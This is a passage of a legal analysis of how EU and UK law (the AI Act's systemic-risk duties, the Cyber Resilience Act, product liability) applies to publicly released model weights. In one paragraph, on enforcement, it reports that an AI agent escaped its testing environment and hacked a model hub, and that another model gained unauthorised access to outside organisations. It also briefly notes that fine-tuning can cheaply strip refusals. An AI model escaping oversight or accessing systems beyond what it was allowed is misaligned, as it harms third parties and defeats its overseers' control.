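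This rule is harder to apply when a hub requires users to open an account, because the hub collects the data and the developer may receive none of it. The guidelines do not cover this situation. It would be harsh to count the hub's data collection against the developer. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the repository ungated.

The guidelines also say that transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation. EU definitions limit microenterprises to fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. This helps such firms when they sell to each other, though few can afford to train a general-purpose model.

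### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption rests on the idea that an open release already provides much of the transparency that documentation is meant to secure. That reasoning is weak for the dangers the Act calls systemic, such as serious harm to public health or security, because an open licence does not make a model that could help someone attack a power grid any safer. The provider of a model with systemic risk therefore owes every duty, whatever the licence.

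The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it. Because providers plan their computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission months before it uploads the weights.

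When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model does not present systemic risks. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on safeguards such as refusal training, because the Commission regards these as reducing a systemic risk that still exists.

A better argument for an older open-weight model is that it is no longer among the most advanced. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model above 10^25 FLOP could therefore escape the classification because newer models are far more capable. The Commission would also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

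Conversely, a developer that trains very efficiently could match the most advanced models with less than 10^25 FLOP. The classification would still apply without the presumption, because it depends on capabilities and not on compute alone. The Commission can also designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

### Which Article 55 duties are hard to meet for public weights?

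Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The European Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle.

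A developer of open weights can evaluate its model before release as well as anyone else. But it has to test more than the version it intends to publish, because users can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. A realistic evaluation would include removing the refusals in the same way and measuring what the altered model can do.

Risks are much harder to mitigate after the weights are uploaded. A company that offers its model only through an API can quickly add a filter for every user. A developer of public weights can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. Filters that run outside the model work only if users install them. The most effective measures therefore come before release: removing dangerous material from the training data, offering API access first while testing continues, or deciding not to publish the weights.

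Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to keep track of and report "relevant information" about serious incidents. The developer may never receive this information, because it has to learn of incidents from news reports, security researchers, hub discussions and companies that use the model. The duty does not seem to cover information that a provider cannot obtain, but a developer that offers no contact address and ignores public reports would find it hard to show that it kept track of incidents.

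The cybersecurity duty serves less purpose once the weights are public, because nobody needs to steal what anyone can download. Protection is very important before release, since a theft would deprive the developer of the choice whether to publish. After release, it still matters for unreleased versions and the developer's computers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, accordingly requires signatories to maintain security measures for a model only until its weights are publicly downloadable or securely deleted.

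Article 55 contains no exception for any of these difficulties. A developer could argue that a duty is impossible to meet after release, and the Commission could reply that the developer chose to release the weights. That reply is strongest for mitigation, because the developer should not have released the weights if the model's remaining risk is acceptable only with monitoring and updates that release makes impossible.

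### Which open-weight models exceed 10^25 FLOP?

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B trained on 9 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both companies published the weights in 2024, so if those releases placed the models on the EU market, the providers have until August 2027 to comply.

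A model with a very large number of weights can still fall below the training-compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its main training run used an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about the choices facing Chinese developers, wrongly treats advanced Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters as subject to the full systemic-risk duties. The Act has no such rule. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. For the newer models the article mentions, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2, the number of parameters alone does not determine whether the duties apply.

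Outsiders can count the weights in a public file, but they cannot see how many tokens the developer trained the model on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that there is no independent technical way to verify the training compute that companies report. It also warns that developers could use techniques such as distillation and fine-tuning to get around compute thresholds. The Commission therefore depends heavily on developers to identify themselves.

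Little is publicly known about whether developers of large open-weight models comply. Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that it complies by other means. The European Commission suggests that these providers compare their own measures with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

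Huxiu also reports that about 190 organisations had signed a different code, on marking AI-generated content, by August 2026, and that the main Chinese developers were not among them. That code supports the transparency duties in Article 50, so not signing it is not evidence that a developer has neglected its copyright policy or its systemic-risk duties.

### When does altering the weights make someone a provider?

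Thousands of people fine-tune open models, and the Act does not specify when one of them becomes the provider of a new model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of this uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model and cites work by Holtman and Chin (2025) on whether some modified models are left unregulated.

According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

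Take the model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens:

- Original training: 70 billion × 15 trillion × 6 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Threshold for a modifier: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens: 70 billion × 1 billion × 6 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

A billion tokens is a lot of text for most fine-tuning projects, but this project uses only one five-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. Few organisations could do so, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test.

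The threshold can be much lower if the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The modifier then uses one third of the general threshold instead of one third of the model's own compute. That is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

| Original model | Threshold if the original compute is known | Threshold if nobody outside can know or estimate it |
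|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

For the 70-billion-weight model, the lower limit corresponds to about 79 billion tokens of further training. Most hobbyists would be far below it, but a company adapting a model to a new language could exceed it. Whether that training makes the company a provider could depend on whether the original developer disclosed its token count. An exempt open-source developer does not have to prepare the technical documentation that would record its computing resources, so the exemption can leave people who build on its work subject to the lower limit.

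Modifiers of open weights can often avoid the lower limit by estimating the original model's training compute. They can count the weights, and many developers announce the number of training tokens. The guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error if whoever makes them documents the assumptions.

A modifier who becomes a provider owes duties only for the modification. The documentation describes what changed, and the copyright policy and training summary cover only the new data. A modifier outside the EU may also need a representative. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

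A modifier can also turn a model without systemic risk into one with systemic risk. If a company downloads the 70-billion-weight model and trains it with a further 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the company exceeds the one-third threshold. When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission also counts the compute used to produce them, so the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the systemic-risk threshold.

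### Does the one-third rule miss dangerous changes?

Compute is a poor measure of some changes. Removing a model's refusals can take very little training but may greatly increase the danger the model poses. This could be a significant change in systemic risk under the general test, even though it is negligible under the numerical test.

In its guidelines, the Commission calls the threshold of one third of the original compute "indicative", which leaves it room to treat someone who makes a small but dangerous modification as a new provider. In its FAQ, it states more firmly that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed that threshold. A modifier could reasonably rely on that statement, although neither document is binding.

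The reasoning behind the threshold places more of the burden on the original developer. The Commission says in paragraph 65 that the developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above one third will change the systemic risk. This implies that it should foresee at least some smaller modifications, and the removal of refusals is among the easiest to predict. The developer of a model with systemic risk should therefore consider the removal of refusals before publishing the weights. This is demanding, but it places the duty on an organisation that has the means to test the model rather than on an anonymous user.

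The threshold can also miss the combined effect of repeated changes. If five unrelated groups in turn each add training worth 20% of the original compute, the added training equals the original, yet no group has crossed the threshold. The guidelines do not explain whether the fifth group should compare its work with the first model or with the version it downloaded, or whether it must count the earlier groups' changes.

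### Compressed, distilled and merged models

The one-third rule also applies when someone other than the original developer compresses the weights. Ordinary quantisation involves little or no training, so the person who uploads the compressed copy does not become a provider.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". If the student is trained from scratch, it is more naturally a new model than a modification, and its developer is its provider if it qualifies as a general-purpose model and is placed on the market. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public training data towards the student's training total, even if the developer later discards the data, but excludes the compute used to train the parent. A student can therefore have much of its parent's ability while remaining well below 10^25 FLOP, which is one reason capabilities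 matter as well as compute.

Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. This may take minutes on an ordinary computer, but under paragraph 121 the merged model's training compute includes the compute used to train all the weights that go into it. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

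It is unclear how this affects a hobbyist who performs the merge. If only the compute used for the merge counts, the hobbyist is far below the one-third threshold. If the second model's training also counts, the hobbyist has modified the first model using as much compute as its original training took. The second reading follows paragraph 121 more closely, but it would impose Article 55 duties on someone who has done no training. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated aim of sparing most people who build on existing models.

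Most merges on public hubs combine fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For these, it makes sense to count the base model's training compute once and add the compute from each fine-tuning run. Two versions of the 70-billion-weight model, each fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens, would add only 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP in total. The guidelines do not give this method, but counting the same training run twice would have no technical justification.

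### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, request corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must take the circumstances into account and may treat adherence to the code of practice as a mitigating factor.

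Outsiders can also start the process. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes three channels that the Commission opened: a complaint tool for the public, one for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. A company that uses free weights could complain if the provider had never published its training summary, but not about missing integration documents if the provider was exempt from preparing them.

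The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out the Commission's most important power over public weights. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that refuses one can be fined.

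The wording does not limit restriction, withdrawal and recall to models with systemic risk. In theory, the Commission could ask a developer to take down a small open model because it has no copyright policy. The Commission would have to show that a takedown was necessary and appropriate, which would be difficult if the developer could write the policy instead.

### What can recall mean for downloaded weights?

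The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so their meaning for models has to be inferred by analogy. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop its further supply. To withdraw weights, the provider could delete its repository, close its API and ask other hubs to remove copies. Restriction could mean something narrower, such as blocking downloads from EU IP addresses.

Recall is harder, because nobody can usefully return a copied file. The Act's definition for systems, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, covers "any measure aiming to achieve" the system's return or shutdown. If the same approach applies to models, a provider must make a serious effort but does not have to succeed. It could warn users publicly, contact the companies it knows have adopted the model, offer a safer replacement and give hubs digital fingerprints of the files so they can find copies.

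The provider may have no legal means of making users delete their copies. The copyright permission in the Apache licence is irrevocable, so a developer that used the licence cannot withdraw that permission from people who follow its terms. Article 93 also applies to providers, not to everyone who has a copy.

Recital 12 of the EU's July 2026 amending regulation supports a realistic approach, though it concerns systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. When people bypass a provider's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given its release strategy, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. Only providers that retain effective control, for instance through a web interface, must track and report misuse. The Commission could sensibly apply the same distinction to model recalls.

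A provider of open weights would not necessarily get lighter treatment. If the Commission knows a recall will achieve little, it has more reason to examine a dangerous model before release, and Article 55 gives it grounds to do so.

### Action so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thinks the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

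The best-known requests concern companies whose models escaped control, not companies that published weights. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, since its duties centre on models already on the market. That question does not arise when weights are uploaded publicly.

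Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked both companies for further details in November. Three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their training compute and test results.

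The AI Office has limited staff for that work. Its AI safety unit had only about 40 people in the autumn of 2026, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Office is therefore likely to concentrate on the largest models and on providers it has reason to suspect. A small developer that uploads a free model without a training summary is in breach if the Act applies to it, but for now the Office is probably most likely to notice through a complaint from a rights holder or a downstream company.

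## How do EU software-security and product-liability rules treat free weights?

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a developer who gives away open-source software does not place it on the market unless the developer monetises it. The Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, also does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who uploads weights may not qualify for either exemption, because it is uncertain whether weights count as software, or as open-source software, under these laws. Neither exemption protects a company that sells a device containing free weights, and the company can be liable if the device injures someone.

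### The rule for open-source software

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess security risks, put the CE mark on the product and fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

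Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to send a first warning when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* explain that this duty also covers products already on the market. The CRA's other requirements apply to a product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it on or after that date.

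Article 3(48) of the Cyber Resilience Act sets two conditions for free and open-source software. The licence must give everyone the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the software, and the source code must be "openly shared". Meshed Insights' *The CRA's Impetus To Openness* (2025) reports that legislators added the second condition deliberately, after checking it with open-source communities, and that it goes beyond the usual Open Source Definition. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) makes clear that this condition excludes software that carries an open-source licence but whose code only paying customers can see.

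An industry coalition thought that draft was too narrow. In its final guidance of July 2026, the Commission clarified that common ways of sharing code upstream (with the original project) or downstream (with those who build on it) can qualify, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*.

Recital 18 has the most important rule for free releases. Supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer does not monetise it, so the software is not on the market and the manufacturer's duties do not arise. This applies regardless of who paid for the development. Regular releases do not by themselves make the supply commercial, whereas the Blue Guide treats regularity as a sign of commercial activity.

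The most obvious way to monetise software is to charge for it. Recital 15 lists others, including selling technical support for more than it costs to provide, using the software as a platform to sell other services, and requiring personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Under the European Commission's draft, for example, a free VPN app is placed on the market if users can pay through it for extra servers, but a free command-line tool is not, even if its maker separately sells optional training.

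### How the open-source clauses came about

The Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act already excluded free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But it listed charging for technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity, with no exception for fees that only covered costs. A programmer who gave a tool away and charged a few companies for support could have had the same duties as a commercial software manufacturer.

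Open-source groups worried that authorities would interpret "commercial" broadly. Publishing or sharing any code might then have raised legal questions, obligations and the risk of fines, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023), a press release from OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. OpenForum Europe welcomed the political agreement of 30 November 2023, in which Parliament and Council accepted that unmonetised supply is not commercial.

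The text of 20 December 2023 also softened the treatment of paid support. Charging for support counts as commercial only if the price exceeds the actual costs. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) reproduces the new clauses.

Under recital 18, a non-profit organisation that develops open-source software is not engaged in a commercial activity if it uses all its earnings after costs for its non-profit objectives. Under the Commission's draft guidance, which applies this rule generously, a non-profit that publishes a free browser and earns money from search-engine partnerships does not place the browser on the market.

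### Lighter duties for stewards

The legislators did not want to leave important open-source projects unsupervised, so they created a new category, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, never an individual, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable, without placing the software on the market.

Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. Their reporting duties depend on the support they give a project. An organisation that only manages a project's brand and events does not have to report exploited vulnerabilities, while one that runs the project's servers must report severe security incidents affecting those servers. Stewards may not use the CE mark, and heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that, unlike manufacturers, they do not face administrative fines.

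If a company publishes a free "community" version of a program and sells a nearly identical paid version, the European Commission treats them as separate products, so the company is the manufacturer of the paid version and the steward of the free one.

An AI company that publishes weights and sells access to the same model through an API is in a similar position. The API would usually fall outside the Act, which covers software that users run themselves but not purely remote services. If the weights qualify as open-source software, the company would probably be at most their steward. That could change if the free release steered users into paid services, as the VPN app does, but weights that run without any connection to the developer don't do this.

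### Who pays when software causes harm?

The Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires an injured person seeking compensation to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December 2026", so the new rules include products placed on the market on 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law.

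The new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985, under which it was uncertain whether software was a product. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a service. The recital lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers.

People can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they use it only for work. They can also claim for lost private data. If an AI agent running on free weights deleted someone's family photographs, the cost of restoring them could count, unless the owner could restore them from a backup for free. Discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

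For those harms, people have to rely on other laws. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. National tort law therefore remains important.

The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in an open repository does not count as making it available on the market unless the developer does so commercially. Under recital 15, if a manufacturer builds non-commercial free software into a product it sells, an injured person can claim against the manufacturer but not the software's developer.

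The starting date again raises the question of whether each copy is placed on the market separately. Suppose a company uploads weights in November 2026 and someone downloads them in January 2027. The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act gives all copies of a program a single date. If that approach applied here too, the weights would stay under the 1985 directive. But the Commission limits the guidance to that Act, so a claimant could argue that the January copy has its own date.

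### Are weights software, a component or information?

One argument for treating weights as information is that the file contains numbers, while the instructions are in the separate program that runs the model. Recital 13 excludes information from the directive, including the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software", and under recital 16 digital files as such are not products. The provider rule in recital 13 does little to bring weights under the directive, because it concerns AI systems, and in the AI Act a model is only a component of a system.

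The exclusion of information matches a 2021 judgment of the Court of Justice, *VI v KRONE-Verlag*. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

This judgment also shows why the exclusion fits weights poorly. The newspaper's advice could hurt someone only if a person read it and acted on it, whereas weights in a robot can cause an injury without anyone reading anything. That is much closer to the recital's reason for covering software, which is that it can cause damage "through its execution". The program that runs the weights is often generic, so most of the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one lies in the weights. It would be strange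 to call that program a product and the weights mere information.

Recital 16 could support either side. It makes an exception for digital manufacturing files, such as a design that controls a 3D printer, because a defective file can produce a dangerous object. A claimant could argue that weights control a machine in much the same way. A developer could reply that the legislators made one exception for files and did not extend it to weights.

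Official guidance has not resolved whether weights are software. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of "computer code". *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, a note by the law firm BCLP, takes this to include all code that lets someone give orders to a computer. The Commission's draft describes computer code as either machine code or source code, both of which consist of instructions, but weights are neither. The AI Act is no clearer, because recital 102 refers to "software and data, including models" without specifying whether a model is software or data.

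According to a footnote in the Commission's draft, computer code itself is not a product under the Product Liability Directive. This is too broad. The footnote cites recital 13, which excludes "mere source code", but the draft defines computer code to include machine code, which is what a computer runs. If the footnote were right, the directive would cover little software. The better reading is probably that code is information when supplied to be read and a product when supplied to be run, and most people who download weights intend to run them.

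*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) assumes that weights are software. It argues that the directive applies fully when developers distribute open-weight models as part of a commercial offering, or when someone integrates them into products that earn revenue. The claim about commercial distribution follows if weights are software. The claim about integration needs a qualification, because under recital 15 the company that sells the product is liable, but a developer who released the software non-commercially is not.

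A court could avoid much of the argument by treating weights as a component. The directive's definition of a component includes any intangible item integrated into a product, which is wider than software. Under Recital 17, traffic data supplied continuously to a navigation system can be a component of that system, although it is information, because it affects safety as much as a physical part does. Weights built into a device affect its safety at least as much. The case for treating weights as a component is weaker when someone runs them on an ordinary computer, because there is no device for them to be a component of.

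Developers might not benefit if their weights are classed as software. To use the open-source rules, they would have to show that they openly share the source code, and nobody has established what a model's source code is. If it means the training code and data, many open-weight models do not qualify, including Mistral 7B, whose developer did not publish its training data. If it means the form in which people usually modify a model, sharing the weights may be enough, since fine-tuning starts from them. The second interpretation seems more practical, and it is closer to the AI Act's exemption, which requires public weights and information on architecture and use but not the training data.

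Llama 3.1 would fail on either view because of its licence. If its weights are software, Meta cannot rely on recital 18 and would have to argue under the general test that it did not supply them commercially. If that argument is wrong, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities already applies to Meta, even though it released the model in 2024.

### A kitchen robot with free weights

Suppose a laboratory in Lyon publishes model weights for free. A firm in Milan builds them into a kitchen robot that it starts selling in 2027. The model miscalculates the owner's position, and the robot spills boiling water on her.

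The Milan firm is liable if the robot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The robot is a product however a court classifies the weights. The firm cannot avoid this liability by showing that the faulty part was free and came from someone else. A warning in the manual would not make a defective robot safe, and under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm which that behaviour causes. The relevant date for this claim is when the firm placed that particular robot on the market, not when the weights were uploaded.

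The laboratory's position depends on the classification:

- **Information:** the owner has no claim against the laboratory under the directive. She could sue under national tort law, where she would usually have to prove fault.
- **Software or a component, released non-commercially:** the laboratory is not liable under the directive, because it never placed a product or component on the market.
- **Software or a component, released commercially:** the laboratory may be liable alongside the Milan firm, if the weights were defective and made the robot defective.

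Even in the third situation, the laboratory would have a reasonable defence, because a component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If the laboratory published a general-purpose model for text and images, and the firm connected it to a kettle without a separate safety sensor, the defect lies mainly in the robot's design. The defence is weaker if the laboratory advertised the model for controlling household robots. If the firm fine-tuned the weights, the laboratory could also argue that the fine-tuning caused the defect.

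*Trustworthy Agentic AI* predicts disputes over what counts as a defect in complex, adaptive systems. Such disputes would be especially hard to resolve for general-purpose weights, because safety under the directive depends partly on a product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, and people use these models for so many different purposes.

The Apache licence's liability disclaimer would not stop the owner from suing the Lyon laboratory, because the directive does not let manufacturers exclude their liability to injured people. But if the Milan firm compensates the owner and then tries to recover the money from the laboratory, the laboratory can invoke the disclaimer, which the firm accepted with the licence.

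The result is less clear without a robot. Suppose the owner had run the weights on her laptop, asked for medical advice and followed a dangerous answer. The laboratory could compare the answer to the newspaper's horseradish tip, and she could reply that she was suing over defective software, not a published text.

### "Commercial activity" in the three laws

All three laws apply to products or models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, but monetisation matters differently under each. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, open-source software that its maker does not monetise does not count as being on the market. An unmonetised model can still be on the market under the AI Act, and not monetising it only helps the provider qualify for an exemption from some duties.

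The Product Liability Directive falls somewhere between them. It excludes non-commercial open-source software, but recital 14 does not repeat the Cyber Resilience Act's rule that unmonetised supply is non-commercial. Recital 26 includes free products supplied as part of a sponsoring campaign, because the supply still has a business character. A claimant could say the same of free weights that advertise a paid API. The developer could cite the Cyber Resilience Act's rule, since the legislators describe the Act as complementary to the directive, but recital 18 of the Act expressly limits the rule to the Act's own purposes.

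| The developer's situation | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free open-source release with optional paid support | Not on the market | Probably excluded, but no express rule on support | Exemption available if the model is on the market |
| Free open-source release beside a paid version | Free version not on the market; a company is its steward | Unsettled | On the market; exemption available |
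| Users must give personal data for marketing | On the market | Covered | Exemption lost |
| Non-profit developer | Not on the market if all earnings after costs serve its non-profit aims | Excluded in principle | No special rule |
| Paid API access only | Usually outside the Act | Covered if the service is software | On the market |

The table assumes that weights are software for the first two laws and that the free releases meet each law's definition of open source.

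Whether paid technical support counts as commercial activity depends heavily on guidance. Recital 103 of the AI Act mentions paid support as a form of monetisation, and *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) finds that the recital's wording on monetised components makes the meaning of "open source" less certain. Recital 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats support sold for more than its cost as a possible sign of commercial activity. The Commission's guidance on both laws is more lenient and accepts optional paid support as long as the free version does not depend on it, but courts are free to prefer the stricter wording of the recitals.

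The Commission approved the content of its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026 but will adopt it formally only once all language versions are ready, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. Orrick reports that the Commission may later publish guidance on how that Act and the AI Act fit together, which would be a natural place to decide whether a file of weights is software.

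## What counts as supplying weights in the UK?

The UK has no general AI statute, so whether a free upload counts as supplying a model depends on which law is being applied. The answer is clearest in copyright law. In 2025 a High Court judge found that downloading published weights in the UK amounts to importing them, and that a company distributes weights when it publishes them on a hub. Product law probably doesn't cover a bare file, because its main statutes deal with physical goods. Under a new criminal offence, it is illegal to supply image generators made for child sexual abuse material. Export law can cover an upload, but it exempts most material that anyone is free to pass on.

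### The position in late 2026

The UK government relies on existing laws and regulators to govern AI in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A spokesperson accepted in September that this may not always be enough. But ministers want an international agreement on safeguards before they introduce a dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that they hope to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to reach that agreement.

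A narrower proposal could become law sooner. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that the government tabled in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing protections. Product law is a good example of this uncertainty.

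### Is a file of weights a product?

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable, without proof of fault, for injuries and damage to private property caused by defective products. Its definition of "supply" includes gifts, so it is wide enough to cover free weights. Producers have a defence if they supplied the product outside the course of a business and without a view to profit, which would help most hobbyists and some universities.

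The difficulty is the word "product", which the Act defines as goods or electricity. Its examples of goods, including substances, crops, ships and vehicles, are all physical. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge said that a disk carrying a faulty program could be defective goods, but that the program by itself was not goods. He didn't need to decide the point, and the case was about a contract, not an injury. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 supports the same distinction by limiting goods to tangible items and setting separate rules for "digital content".

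In *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that downloaded software can be "goods" under the rules on commercial agents. The supplier in that case charged a fee and granted a permanent licence, so the ruling offers little help with a free download.

The distinction has odd results. If a company hands out weights on memory sticks at a conference, someone injured by the model can argue that the stick was a defective product, but the argument is much weaker if the company uploads the same file to a model hub.

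If the Milan firm's kitchen robot scalds its owner in Manchester, she can claim against the firm and the business that imported the robot into the UK, because the robot is a product. A claim against the Lyon laboratory under the 1987 Act would probably fail, because a component must also be a product. She would have to sue it for negligence instead, and prove that it owed her a duty of care and was careless.

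British safety law still uses the EU's phrase "placing on the market". Under the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, producers may not place an unsafe consumer product on the market, and this can include a free product if its supplier is acting commercially. The regulations don't expressly require a product to be tangible, so one could argue that they cover consumer software.

That argument is weaker under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets ministers make new rules on the marketing and use of products. The Act defines a product as a tangible item that results from a method of production. Ministers could use it to set requirements for a toy that runs a language model, including the toy's software, but apparently not for the model's weights on a hub.

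The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025, partly because the 1987 Act fits software and AI poorly. Its recommendations will not change the law unless Parliament acts on them.

### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland follows many EU rules on goods under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps its border with Ireland open. The framework lists the EU laws that apply there. If the EU replaces a listed law, the replacement can also apply, but an entirely new law applies only if the UK and the EU agree.

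The AI Act was a new law and was not on the original list of EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland. Unless the UK and the EU agree to add it, its rules for general-purpose models don't apply there as local law. A developer in Belfast is then in the same position as one anywhere else outside the EU.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies in Northern Ireland because it replaced a listed directive. It covers any "item" supplied to consumers and uses "placing on the market" in the same sense as the AI Act. A company that offers weights to consumers in Belfast could therefore face a dispute over whether a file is an "item", as well as the British dispute over whether it counts as goods.

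### Getty Images and the imported model

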